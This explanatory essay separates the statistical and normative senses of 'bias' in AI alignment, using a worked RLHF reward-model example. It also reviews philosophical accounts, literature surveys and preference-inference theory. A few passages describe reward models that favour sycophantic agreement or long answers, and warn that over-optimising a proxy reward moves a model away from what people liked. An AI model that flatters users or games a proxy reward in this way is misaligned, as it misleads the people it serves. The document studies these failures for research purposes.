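# Statistical and Normative Senses of "Bias" in AI Alignment Research

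## What "bias" means in statistics, data collection, fairness and goal-setting

In AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, "bias" means deviation from a standard that writers often leave unstated. The standard can be a true value, a population, a rule of fairness or a goal. For example, a reward model is trained on human comparisons to score answers, and researchers might interpret the sentence "the reward model is biased" in different ways. A statistician could take it to mean that the scores would miss the correct value on average if the study were repeated many times. A survey researcher could take it to mean that the people who made the comparisons differ from the people who will use the system. Someone who studies discrimination would look for unfair treatment of a social group in the scores. Someone who worries about the goals of AI systems would suspect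 that the model rewards the wrong thing, such as agreement with the user, even if it does so precisely.

Researchers currently use "bias" in all four senses. An appendix to *DLER* (2025), which presents a method for training language models to reason more briefly, proves that an estimate used in training is biased in the statistical sense. The software package *balance* (2023) corrects survey samples that are biased because the wrong mix of people answered. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) uses "bias" to mean stereotypes of race, religion, gender and profession. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a biased reward is one that favours agreement because the people who supplied the comparisons favoured it. A reward model can be unbiased in one sense and badly biased in another, so a reader who picks the wrong sense will probably pick the wrong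 remedy.

Davat (2023), in *What is the meaning of "bias" in AI?*, traces the English noun "bias" to the game of bowls, where around 1560 it described unbalanced balls that strayed from their intended line. Philosophers have since built general theories of what such deviations share, but a reader of a technical paper mostly needs to know what standard the deviation is measured against.

### How comparisons become a reward

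A language model first learns to predict text by training on a large body of human writing. Developers then adjust it with preference data, which are records of which of two or more answers people liked better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps. Workers called annotators rank possible answers by some criterion. Where several people judged the same answer, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model on the combined rankings, and finally uses reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

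Consider a prompt with two candidate replies, X and Y, and 90 annotators who each name the one they prefer. The quantity of interest is the share of people who prefer X. Reward models usually turn such shares into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also takes as its starting point:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y))

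Here r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If 64% of annotators choose X, a model that fits this pair exactly scores X higher than Y by ln(0.64/0.36), about 0.58. At 50% the scores are equal, and below 50% Y scores higher. An error in the share therefore causes an error in the score difference.

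The reinforcement learning step needs a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically the language model as it stood before this stage. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the training objective as the average reward minus this penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward is "at best a proxy objective" (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), and optimising a proxy too hard moves the model away from what people liked. A related method, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, so it inherits any flaws in them.

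RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results. Developers can replace annotators with an AI judge, a language model that grades or compares models' answers. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Estimator bias and the price of removing it

The estimand is the quantity that researchers, or the designers of a training method, want to find out. The estimator is the rule that turns data into a guess at it. Estimator bias is the average of those guesses, over all the data sets that might have come up, minus the true value:

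estimator bias = E[estimate] − true value

For now, the estimand is the rate at which annotators of this kind prefer X, assumed here to be 0.64. The plain estimator divides the number of votes for X by 90. Its average is exactly 0.64, so its bias is zero. A padded estimator adds five imaginary votes for X and five for Y before dividing, which keeps a small sample from producing an extreme answer. On average it gives (57.6 + 5)/100 = 0.626, a bias of −0.014.

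The padded estimator is nevertheless the better one here, because bias is only one source of error. The other is variance, which measures how much the guesses scatter around their own average. Each error is the distance from the estimate to the average estimate, plus the distance from the average estimate to the truth. Square that sum and average it over all possible data sets, and the cross term disappears, since distances from an average cancel out. What remains is:

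mean squared error = (estimator bias)² + variance

The plain estimator is unbiased, so its mean squared error equals its variance, 0.64 × 0.36/90 = 0.00256. Padding cuts the variance to 0.00207 and adds a squared bias of 0.00020, for a total of 0.00227, about 11% less. Statisticians often accept some bias to reduce the total error in this way. Whether padding helps depends on the true preference rate. If annotators had preferred X at a rate of 0.95, the same padding would have more than quadrupled the error.

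Requiring an estimator to have zero bias can produce absurd estimates. Suppose telephone calls arrive at random at a steady rate, and an engineer counts the calls in one minute to estimate the probability of no calls in the next two. The only unbiased estimator is 1 when the count is even and −1 when it is odd. After counting 100 calls, the engineer would estimate that silence is certain, and after counting 101, that it has a probability of −1, which is impossible.

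Language-model training involves the same trade between bias and variance when it estimates the gradient, the direction in which each step should adjust the model. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) compares each answer's reward with a baseline, and uses a shrinkage rule related to the padding above to pull that baseline towards a shared average. Across the four comparisons it reports, the variance of the gradient was 11% to 67% lower than with a standard baseline. Bias can also hinder progress later in training. In *ABC* (2026), a biased gradient estimate did better than the proposed method at first, then slowed down while the proposed method kept improving. Alignment researchers also use the split between bias and variance to describe the failures of AI systems themselves.

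### Sampling bias

Sampling bias is error caused by systematic differences between the people or cases in a study and the population of interest. Suppose 80% of the annotators belong to group A, where 70% prefer X, and the other 20% belong to group B, where 40% prefer X. The panel rate is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, the figure used so far. The people who will use the system are split evenly between the groups, so their rate is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If the estimand is the users' rate, the panel overstates it by 0.09, and this error can't be detected from the panel's total vote alone.

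Statistical bias consists of estimator bias and sampling bias. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes in a footnote that, strictly speaking, statisticians attribute bias to estimators and not to data. The panel is an accurate record of its own members' votes and is misleading only when someone uses it to learn about users.

A larger panel of the same make-up does not remove the bias. Survey researchers separate errors of representation (who answered) from errors of measurement (what the answers recorded), and *balance* notes that a bigger sample overcomes neither. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*. In India in 2021, a survey run through Facebook drew about 25,000 responses a week and overstated the share of adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine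 dose by 37 percentage points on average. A designed telephone survey of about 2,700 people a week was off by 14 points. Judged by mean squared error, the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a simple random sample of two people. Because the survey was so large, its variance was tiny and almost all the error was squared bias, which the usual margin of error does not include.

Whether an 80/20 panel is a fault depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. Annotators may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the right panel is the one that best reproduces those judgments. They may supply evidence, in which case factual questions require expertise and questions about community opinion require a representative pool. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system behaves, which Coyne thinks is plausible only if they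 are a random or representative selection of the public. The gap of 0.09 counts as sampling bias because the goal in the example is to find out the users' opinion. A company that only wanted to apply its own policy would have to check the panel against its policy team.

### Social bias and value misspecification

Social bias is systematic treatment of a social group that violates a standard of fairness. Even perfectly measured data can have this bias. Mitchell and colleagues imagine a court system that measures crime without error. Its data would have no statistical bias but would still be biased in the normative sense, because crime rates partly reflect unjust social arrangements, including what the law counts as a crime.

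Researchers have to state their fairness standard explicitly, because fairness rules conflict. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, list conditions such as equal error rates and equal rates of favourable decisions across groups, and note that several of them cannot hold at the same time. The level of measurement also matters. The leading reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested tended to prefer anti-stereotypical text on race or religion and stereotypical text on gender or profession. Averaging across these categories can give a score near zero, which looks neutral only because the opposite preferences cancel out.

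Value misspecification is a gap between the target a system is trained or scored on and the target people intend. Suppose annotators and users both judge the two replies at a glance, and X reads well but contains a mistake. If users checked both replies carefully, the share preferring X would be 0.45. The users' rate of 0.55 then accurately measures their quick judgments but exceeds the intended target by 0.10. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* isolates this kind of fault by analysing the reward a model would learn if finite samples added no noise. That reward still favours agreement when raters prefer replies that affirm the stance in the prompt. Length bias, which *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* describes as high scores for long responses regardless of how much they help, is another example. Social bias and value misspecification together make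 up normative bias, since both depend on a judgment about what ought to be.

Whether a discrepancy counts as bias in the statistical or the normative sense depends on the estimand. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement, in which each label is a true value plus error from the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator and passing circumstances such as fatigue. If an item has one true label, a tendency that most annotators share moves the average estimate away from it, which is estimator bias. But the framework also allows the true label to differ between annotators, in which case some of the same variation is not error. In the running example, if the researchers' estimand was the carefully checked share, the 0.10 is measurement error and contributes to estimator bias. If they only asked what users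 prefer at first sight, the 0.10 is not an error, and a critic would have to make the normative argument that they asked the wrong question.

Two further senses appear in the same literature. Inductive bias is a learner's built-in tendency to choose some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. Without it, no learner could generalise beyond its examples. Cognitive bias is a systematic tendency for human judgment to differ from what a rational person would conclude.

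### Splitting a gap of 0.176

The padded estimator gives 0.626 on average and the intended target is 0.45. The total gap of 0.176 splits into three parts.

| Part | Calculation | Size | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator bias | 0.626 − 0.64 | −0.014 | More judgments, or no padding |
| Sampling bias | 0.64 − 0.55 | +0.09 | Reweighting, or a panel that matches the users |
| Value misspecification | 0.55 − 0.45 | +0.10 | A new question to annotators |
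| Total | 0.626 − 0.45 | +0.176 | |

More data from the same panel reduces the estimator bias, which equals −1.4/(n + 10) for n judgments, to practically zero at 9,000. The total gap grows from 0.176 to 0.190 because the padding had been pulling the estimate down towards one half and offsetting a little of the excess. The scatter shrinks, leaving the developer with a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.65, which excludes both the users' rate and the intended target. Extra judgments cancel random slips but not slips that all point the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that when the condition raters are in while they work shifts their judgments, a reward model is likely to absorb those shifts as if they were preferences.

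Reweighting removes the 0.09 sampling bias. Each vote from group A counts 0.625 times (0.5/0.8) and each vote from group B 2.5 times (0.5/0.2), which brings the average of the plain estimator to 0.55. Reweighting also increases the variance, because the 18 people in group B now determine half the result. The typical scatter of the estimate rises from about 0.05 to about 0.064. With the padding still in place, the average would be 0.545, so reweighting also shrinks the estimator bias, to −0.005. The sizes in the table therefore apply only before any correction is made.

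Reweighting also assumes that the group B members on the panel resemble the group B members among the users, and that the developer knows which groups matter. These assumptions often fail in practice. The Facebook sample in India was 84% male before weighting and 66% after, compared with 52% of adults in the census. The weights did not adjust for education, and 74% of the weighted sample had been to college, compared with 13% of the population.

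Neither repair changes the 0.10 gap. A perfectly representative panel of any size, answering the same question at the same speed, would still return 0.55. To reach 0.45, the developer has to change what annotators do, for instance by asking them to verify the claims in each reply before choosing. Small changes in wording can also change the target. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an output offensive, which gathers evidence about public opinion, with asking whether the system should be able to produce it, which calls for a decision.

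In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that this question of validity comes before the question of how to combine votes, because people readily give answers even when they have no settled view. When the researchers dropped the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. However, dropping annotators also changes who is on the panel, so some of the flips may come from the different sample rather than from better measurement.

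The parts also affect the trained model differently. At 0.626, the reward model scores X about 0.52 higher than Y. At the users' true rate of 0.55, X still leads, but by 0.20, so in this example the unbalanced panel exaggerates the margin. At 0.45, Y leads by 0.20, so asking the wrong question reverses the ranking. No analysis of the 90 votes could have revealed this reversal, because the figure of 0.45 has to come from other data, such as a smaller study in which people did check.

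The table does not cover fairness between the groups. If the developer corrects the panel, the estimate for first-sight preferences is 0.55 on average and X wins. A system that gives everyone X then gives 70% of group A the reply they prefer, but only 40% of group B. Estimating the users' average correctly does not settle whether that is acceptable. The system is fair if the rule is that every group should receive the same replies, but it misses by 30 percentage points if every group should have the same chance of receiving the reply it prefers. Sending X to group A and Y to group B would satisfy 70% of group A and 60% of group B, but it would mean treating people according to their group, which the same-replies rule forbids.

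## How researchers define bias and what reviews of the literature find

The senses of "bias" in statistics, fairness and goal-setting all involve a departure from a standard. Philosophers disagree about whether this similarity makes them a single concept. If it does, switching between senses mid-argument might look harmless, so the question affects how strictly researchers need to keep them apart.

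### Bias as departure from a standard

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, argued that debate about algorithms is hampered because some people use "bias" as a neutral description and others as a criticism. Their taxonomy of algorithmic bias starts from the older, neutral meaning, in which "bias simply refers to deviation from a standard". This meaning covers both statistical bias in an estimate and moral bias in a judgment.

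Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, added that the deviation must be systematic. Their example is a university that uses records of past students to predict which new students will succeed. The predictions have statistical bias if they depart systematically from those records, and moral bias if they depend illegitimately on a student's gender. A model can have one kind of bias without the other. The same code can be unbiased at one university and biased at another, because bias depends on where and for what purpose people use the model.

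Danks and London's definition covers too much. Waters and Honenberger (2025) point out in *AI biases as asymmetries* that every crime is a bias under this definition, since it deviates from the law, and so is the performance of an athlete who fails a tryout. Requiring the deviation to be systematic excludes a single crime but not habitual theft, which nobody would call a bias.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives a more developed version in his book *Bias* (2022). In the critical sense, bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. A referee who tends to favour the home side is biased in this sense, but a single bad call would not be enough. Kelly also recognises a neutral sense, in which a coin that usually lands heads is biased because it departs from the pattern of a fair coin, with no criticism implied. The account helps explain why people who disagree so often accuse each other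 of bias. Each side judges both the other's reasoning and its own by the norms it takes to be genuine, and tends to find nothing wrong with its own.

Kelly also noticed that the norms in typical cases of bias require symmetry, such as the same treatment for both teams or equal chances for heads and tails. Waters and Honenberger use this observation to define bias in AI as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". This definition excludes theft and the failed tryout but includes many asymmetries in AI systems, such as uneven data collection, uneven accuracy across subjects and uneven decisions across groups. Some of these are desirable, because a data set should reflect the unevenness of the world it describes.

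Waters and Honenberger give three grounds for objecting to an asymmetry: it may make a system less accurate about something the system is supposed to represent, distribute resources or attention unfairly, or break a valid rule of procedure, such as the laws of probability. These objections can still fail in some contexts, for instance when a small inaccuracy prevents a larger one. They therefore ask anyone who alleges bias to specify which symmetry is broken and explain why breaking it is undesirable.

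The distinction between a critical and a neutral sense of "bias" is disputed. Kelly uses it to answer counterexamples to the main account and to reply to sceptics who doubt that the external world exists. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues that the distinction supports neither response. If Berker is right, defenders of the account can't answer counterexamples just by assigning them to the neutral sense.

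Statistics provides another test of the symmetry definition. The usual estimator of a population's variance, which divides by n − 1, has an estimator bias of zero. But with five draws from a bell-shaped population, it is too low about 59% of the time, and its overestimates are less frequent but larger on average. Statisticians still call it unbiased because their definition requires only that the errors average to zero. The word "symmetry" alone doesn't specify whether to compare the total size of the overestimates and underestimates or how often each occurs.

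### Bias as a way of settling what evidence leaves open

*Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) reviews Kelly's account alongside a rival, the functional account, which Johnson and the philosopher Louise Antony have championed. On the functional account, a bias is whatever steers a system towards one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision has biases in this sense. A shaded circle on a page could be a bump, a hollow or a flat patch of ink, but people see a bump or a hollow because the visual system assumes that light comes from above. This assumption is usually correct and breaks no obvious norm. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is of the same kind.

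Social bias fits the pattern too. Johnson imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. One openly believes that women are worse at abstract thought, one sincerely endorses equality but has an unexplained feeling that she is unsuitable, and the third is a program trained on the records of successful past students, most of them men. All three infer from the fact that she is a woman that she does not belong, but they do so through different processes, so a remedy for one may not correct the others. Argument might change a conscious belief, but Johnson suggests that a bias in perception calls for repeated exposure to people who contradict the stereotype.

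A fourth evaluator sees only test scores, not the applicant's gender. If women score lower because they have less access to test preparation, this procedure can also count as biased under the functional account, since it carries a pattern of disadvantage from the wider society into the decision. It would not count as biased under an account limited to prejudiced beliefs.

The functional account does not explain when a bias is bad, and Kelly's account has difficulty with useful biases. Johnson thinks the two accounts converge on cases where neutrality is impossible. For example, a donkey midway between two identical bales of hay would starve if it treated like cases alike. If it always went left, it would break a symmetry, as Kelly's account requires of a bias, and settle a choice that the evidence left open, as the functional account requires.

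Johnson aims to give a Carnapian explication of bias, which means replacing a messy everyday concept with a more exact one designed for a purpose. Johnson doesn't claim to have shown that all biases belong to one natural kind. A successful explication would give researchers a useful common concept, but it would not show that they already mean the same thing by "bias".

An estimator can be biased in the functional sense without being biased in the statistical sense, as the padded estimator from the example of the 90 annotators shows. Its padding is a bias in the functional sense because it builds in an assumption that pulls estimates towards one half. If the annotators' true preference rate were exactly 0.5, the padding would still affect individual estimates, but they would equal the true rate on average, so the estimator bias would be zero.

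### Proposals to narrow the word

Other writers want to use the word more narrowly. Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, trace one technical meaning to ADALINE, an early neural network from 1960. An artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant that engineers call the bias. Lindloff and Siegert distinguish this constant, which is unrelated to prejudice, from social bias, and they want critics to use the word "discrimination" for harmful unequal treatment.

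They support the change with a thought experiment in which planners survey every child in the world to design a single school curriculum. The data have no sampling bias, yet it seems unfair to expect a physically disabled boy and a girl who is selectively mute to learn the same things at the same speed as everyone else. The example supports the conclusion that an unbiased model can be unfair, but it fits their definition of discrimination poorly. They define discrimination as distinguishing between people along irrelevant lines, whereas the single curriculum is unfair because it ignores relevant differences.

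Their proposal also uses "technical bias" for two unrelated things, the constant in a neuron and systematic errors in a model's predictions. Estimator bias and sampling bias would still need a name of their own. Using the word "discrimination" also leaves open the normative question of which differences between people are relevant to a decision.

In *Conservative AI and social inequality*, Zajko (2020) takes a sociological approach to bias and discusses a 2020 Twitter argument among AI researchers. The argument was about a system that turned low-resolution pictures of non-white people, including Barack Obama, into white faces. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, said that such systems are biased when their data are biased. Some people defended this as a technical explanation, while others accused LeCun of ignoring years of work on racism in AI. Zajko notes that the participants had different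 implicit ideas of what "bias" meant.

Zajko finds two basic meanings of "bias" in the literature: inaccuracy and undesirability. Better data and models can correct an inaccuracy, but they do not help when an image search shows only men for a job that men dominate. Calling that result biased expresses disapproval without saying what would be better. Zajko adds that a world without bias could still have predatory lenders, if they targeted everyone equally. Zajko argues that researchers should discuss inequality, power and the kind of society they want when the problem lies in society.

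This advice is part of an openly political argument that AI research should help change the social order instead of preserving it. However, someone who wanted to preserve that order could use the distinction between accuracy and acceptability equally well. The vocabulary of inequality suits a system that serves poor people badly, but it adds little to the description of a reward model that scores long answers too highly for everyone. Zajko accepts that the accuracy sense of bias works well for technical problems.

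### Why the evidence differs even if the form is shared

Mixing the senses would cause errors even if the unifying view is right and every bias is a systematic departure from some standard. This is because departures from different standards take different evidence to establish.

In a hypothetical example, a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups. Its loan officers approve 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second, and everyone they approve repays. The bank then trains a model that copies the officers' decisions perfectly. The model makes no errors in either group when a researcher checks it against those decisions, so it passes any test that compares the two groups' error rates.

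Now suppose that 50 people in each group would have repaid. The officers wrongly refused 20 creditworthy applicants, all of them in the second group, and the model repeats the mistake. Measured against repayment, it refuses none of the creditworthy people in the first group and 40% of those in the second. The bank can't learn this from its records, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Fazelpour and Danks discuss this as the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

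Alternatively, suppose that only 30 people in the second group would have repaid, because discrimination by employers has kept their incomes low. The bank's records are the same as before, but the model is now accurate about repayment. A critic can still object that it passes on the effects of an injustice. Repayment data alone would not settle that objection. The critic also needs evidence about employers and wages, and an argument about what lenders owe to people whom others have treated unfairly.

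Hellström and colleagues contrast the world as it is with the world as it should be. Most statistical tests for a biased model treat the recorded labels as correct. If those labels are biased human decisions, a model that passes is just as biased as the people who made them. That may be fine in a model that predicts a bank's decisions, but it is a serious flaw in one that advises the bank on what to decide.

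Hellström and colleagues sort biases by where they enter the machine learning process. Some are already present in the world, some arise when people specify, measure, sample or label the data, and some arise in the learning itself. They reserve the term "model bias" for bias in the finished model, and they stress that a bias at an earlier stage may or may not produce it. Showing that annotators have a bias therefore does not show that the trained model has it.

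The taxonomy also shows why "reducing bias" can be ambiguous. To reduce social bias, a developer might require equal error rates across groups. This requirement leaves the learning algorithm fewer functions to choose from, which increases its inductive bias.

Statistical and normative questions meet at one step, the choice of an estimand. The university that wants to predict success has to decide what success is. Fazelpour and Danks list grades, respect from fellow students, the prestige of a graduate's employer and later salary as candidates. Even the choice between first-year and second-year grades can matter. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, a model that predicts first-year grades will rate them lower than one that predicts second-year grades. Those lower ratings could hurt them if used for admissions, but could help them if used to decide who gets extra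 support.

People with different values will therefore choose different targets. In politics they can sometimes agree on a policy that serves several aims, but Fazelpour and Danks argue that such agreement is seldom possible for algorithms, because different values almost always lead to different training objectives. The choice of target still need not be arbitrary, and some questions that come after it are factual. For example, someone who cares about salaries and someone who cares about grades can agree that an estimator overstates first-year grades by two points on average.

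### What the reviews counted

In *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020), Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues surveyed 146 papers about bias in natural language processing. They found that the papers' conceptions of bias were inconsistent, according to Ghosh and Wilson's *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025). Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to define the term and supplied a checklist of questions to help.

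Ghosh and Wilson then reviewed ten years of research on bias in AI systems and language models. They searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics and the proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and of NeurIPS and AAAI, two general AI conferences. They screened 727 abstracts and analysed 189 papers in full. Their main finding is that 155 of the 189 papers (82%) did not define bias.

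That figure depends on what counts as a definition. Of the 155 papers, 61 gave only examples of bias, and the other 94 defined or measured it with a formula. If a formula counts as a definition, the share of papers without a definition drops to 32%.

The stricter count has some merit, because a formula can specify a standard without justifying it. One paper in the sample measured gender bias in an image search by the scaled difference between the numbers of images of men and of women, which makes equal numbers the standard. Another researcher might have compared the results with the actual share of women in each occupation, and the formula gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other. A paper like this defines its measure exactly but still needs an argument that the disparity it measures is wrong.

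The review's figures conflict, so it is hard to tell whether practice improved after 2020. Its abstract reports that 94 of the 155 papers without a definition appeared in the last five years, but its introduction gives the figure as 74 of 136. The review also gives 94 as the number of papers with only a mathematical definition. The 2020 survey was cited more than 1,400 times in under five years, but Ghosh and Wilson found only three papers that explicitly followed its advice when defining bias.

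The review also found that 151 of the 189 papers on "bias" covered gender, and 138 of those treated it as binary. Some researchers explained that labelled data on men and women were easy to obtain, and some treated gender as a test case for other kinds of bias. A method that works for two gender labels may not work for caste or disability, so a claim to have reduced "social bias" can be much broader than the experiment behind it. Only 20 papers gave practical guidance on using their findings in real systems.

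Ghosh and Wilson's sample has gaps because they looked at only the first 250 search results for each of NeurIPS (out of 3,980) and AAAI (out of 3,350). Which papers they considered therefore depended on the search engine's ranking.

For *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) found 16,464 papers with "bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, and kept 6,520 after removing duplicates, older papers and those that matched none of their AI search terms. These were too many to read, so they used topic modelling, a statistical method that looks for groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats each abstract as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of more and less probable words. They used a statistical criterion to set the number of topics at 39.

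The researchers ran the model three times and kept the 24 topics that appeared in every run. Two of them then judged whether each topic made sense and whether it had to do with bias. They agreed on whether it made sense for 91.7% of the topics, and on whether it had to do with bias for 75%. The team removed six topics and grouped the remaining 18 into four themes: algorithmic bias, application-specific bias, data bias, and social and ethical bias. Across these themes they saw a technical conception of bias as a departure from accuracy and a sociotechnical conception of bias as unfairness that arises from the interaction between systems and society.

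Jarrahi and colleagues conclude that the research community lacks a shared understanding of bias and needs a more cohesive one. However, some of their topics only show that the word has unrelated meanings. One topic concerns the constants inside neural networks, and another concerns the "bias field", a smooth distortion in images from magnetic resonance scanners. An engineer who tunes such a constant and a sociologist who studies discrimination have no disagreement to resolve, and they would gain little from a common definition. Confusion is a risk only where one sense can plausibly be mistaken for another, as in a sentence about a biased reward model.

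The line between the two conceptions is also less clear than the four themes make it seem. The researchers place data bias on the sociotechnical side, but one of its four topics covers faster training of image-recognition networks, and another covers search algorithms designed to favour promising solutions. They describe work on both topics as narrowly technical and acknowledge that the mapping between themes and conceptions is not rigid.

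A more basic limitation is that topic modelling separates these papers mostly by subject, not by what they mean by "bias". Every paper in the collection contains the word, so the model has to distinguish them by the rest of their vocabulary. This is probably why the 18 topics look like a list of research areas, including cybersecurity, medicine and computer vision. A single topic can contain several meanings of "bias". In the information retrieval topic, the word describes both a deliberate adjustment that improves search results and a distortion in the data on what users click. To interpret the topics, the coders read the 20 most relevant papers for each, or at most 360 papers, about 6% of the collection.

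Authors often define bias in the body of a paper, so an abstract without a definition is weak evidence that the paper lacks one. An abstract also rarely reveals what a study used as its reference point, or whether the study measured a departure from one standard and drew a conclusion about another. Readers can detect that mistake only by following the argument from the measurement to the conclusion. Ghosh and Wilson did analyse full papers, but they checked whether each paper defined bias, not whether its conclusion matched its evidence. A paper's reasoning can be sound even if it never defines the word, and a careful definition doesn't guarantee that the rest of the paper follows it.

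None of these reviews aimed to sample alignment research. Jarrahi and colleagues searched for "reinforcement learning" but used no terms for alignment, reward models or human feedback. The most common conferences in their reinforcement learning topic include two on robotics, and that topic's most representative paper is about learning from previously recorded data. Ghosh and Wilson left research on AI safety to future work. They also excluded studies of biases unrelated to human identity, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, which removes much of the work on AI judges. A few relevant papers still got through, including one that compares the biases of human and AI judges. The 82% figure therefore can't be applied to alignment papers, and how often they leave "bias" undefined is unknown.

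## Whether behaviour alone can separate human biases from human preferences

To help people, an AI system has to find out what they want, and the most plentiful evidence is what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning methods look for a reward function, a score for each action in each situation, that would explain a person's choices. The usual methods assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but cognitive biases push choices in consistent directions. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person values.

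### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

More observation does not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The observer only has to split this policy into two parts. The reward R represents what the person wants, and the planner p represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and limitation. A split fits the behaviour if

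p(R) = π

This is one equation with two unknowns, the planner and the reward. Any reward can satisfy it, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π.

Suppose Dana decides on Monday to skip the cake at Friday's party, but eats it on Friday. Most people would say that Dana wants to be healthy but gave in to temptation. Hyperbolic discounting, a standard model of temptation, can express this by dividing the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Suppose eating the cake is worth 6 on Friday, and skipping it brings a health benefit worth 10 on Saturday. On Monday the cake is worth 6/5 = 1.2 and the health benefit 10/6 = 1.67, so Dana plans to skip the cake. On Friday the cake is worth 6 and the health benefit only 10/2 = 5, so Dana eats it. Other combinations of preferences and bias fit the same two choices.

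| What Dana wants | How Dana chooses | Verdict on eating the cake |
|---|---|---|
| Health (10) more than cake (6) | Picks the highest discounted value | A mistake |
| To plan a diet on Monday and eat cake on Friday | Perfectly rationally | The right choice |
| The opposite of both choices | Always picks the worst option | A mistake, and so was the plan |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | Neither right nor wrong |
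| Cake (−6) more than health (−10) | Picks the lowest discounted value | The right choice, but the plan was a mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show three ways to split any policy into a planner and a reward. The first pairs a rational planner with a reward of 1 for every action the person takes and 0 for all others. The second pairs a planner that always minimises reward with the same reward, but with its sign reversed. The third pairs an indifferent planner, which outputs the policy whatever the reward is, with a reward of zero everywhere. They call these splits degenerate because they fit the behaviour without explaining it.

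Asking Dana does not solve the problem. If Dana says on Saturday that eating the cake was a mistake, that statement is one more action in the policy, and the split that treats Dana as rational can account for it by adding a reward for saying so.

Rewards are ambiguous even when people choose rationally. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that expert behaviour identifies a reward only up to a term that depends on the situation, so several rewards can lead to the same best actions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that some of this ambiguity is harmless and that watching a rational person in enough different environments can resolve the rest. If the planner is unknown, the ambiguity remains however many environments the observer sees. Whatever an AI assistant then does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst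 possible loss.

### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a split by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In any split that fits, applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no such split can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into any of the three degenerate splits, so all three are close to the minimum complexity. Counting the program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the degenerate splits.

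This shows that the degenerate splits are simple, but not that the split people would endorse is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann offer the second claim only as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible split must contain a lot of detail about human biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. However, the policy is complex too, and the sensible split might be the shortest way to generate it, in which case the degenerate splits would be slightly longer. Anyone defending the conjecture also needs to explain why simplicity should fail here when it seems to work in physics, where one could likewise replace the laws of nature with a bare list of events.

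The argument about reversed signs does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. A preference for simplicity might favour one version by a few bits, but that is weak evidence for choosing between opposite accounts of what someone wants. In Dana's case, the first and last rows of the table differ on whether the mistake was the cake or the diet.

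### What calling a choice a bias assumes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. Anyone who calls Dana's eating the cake a lapse is using such an assumption, perhaps that people's calm plans reveal their preferences better than their choices when cake is in front of them. Someone else could agree about everything Dana has done or ever will do and still think that the plan expressed guilt about other people's expectations and that Dana really wanted the cake.

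People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Nearly everyone thinks the taste of chocolate may affect what a person pays for it, but the last digits of their social security number should not. Psychologists can therefore call the effect of the digits anchoring bias without much argument. Other cases are disputed. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, in which participants disagreed about which answer was rational. Some changed their minds when they heard an argument for the other side.

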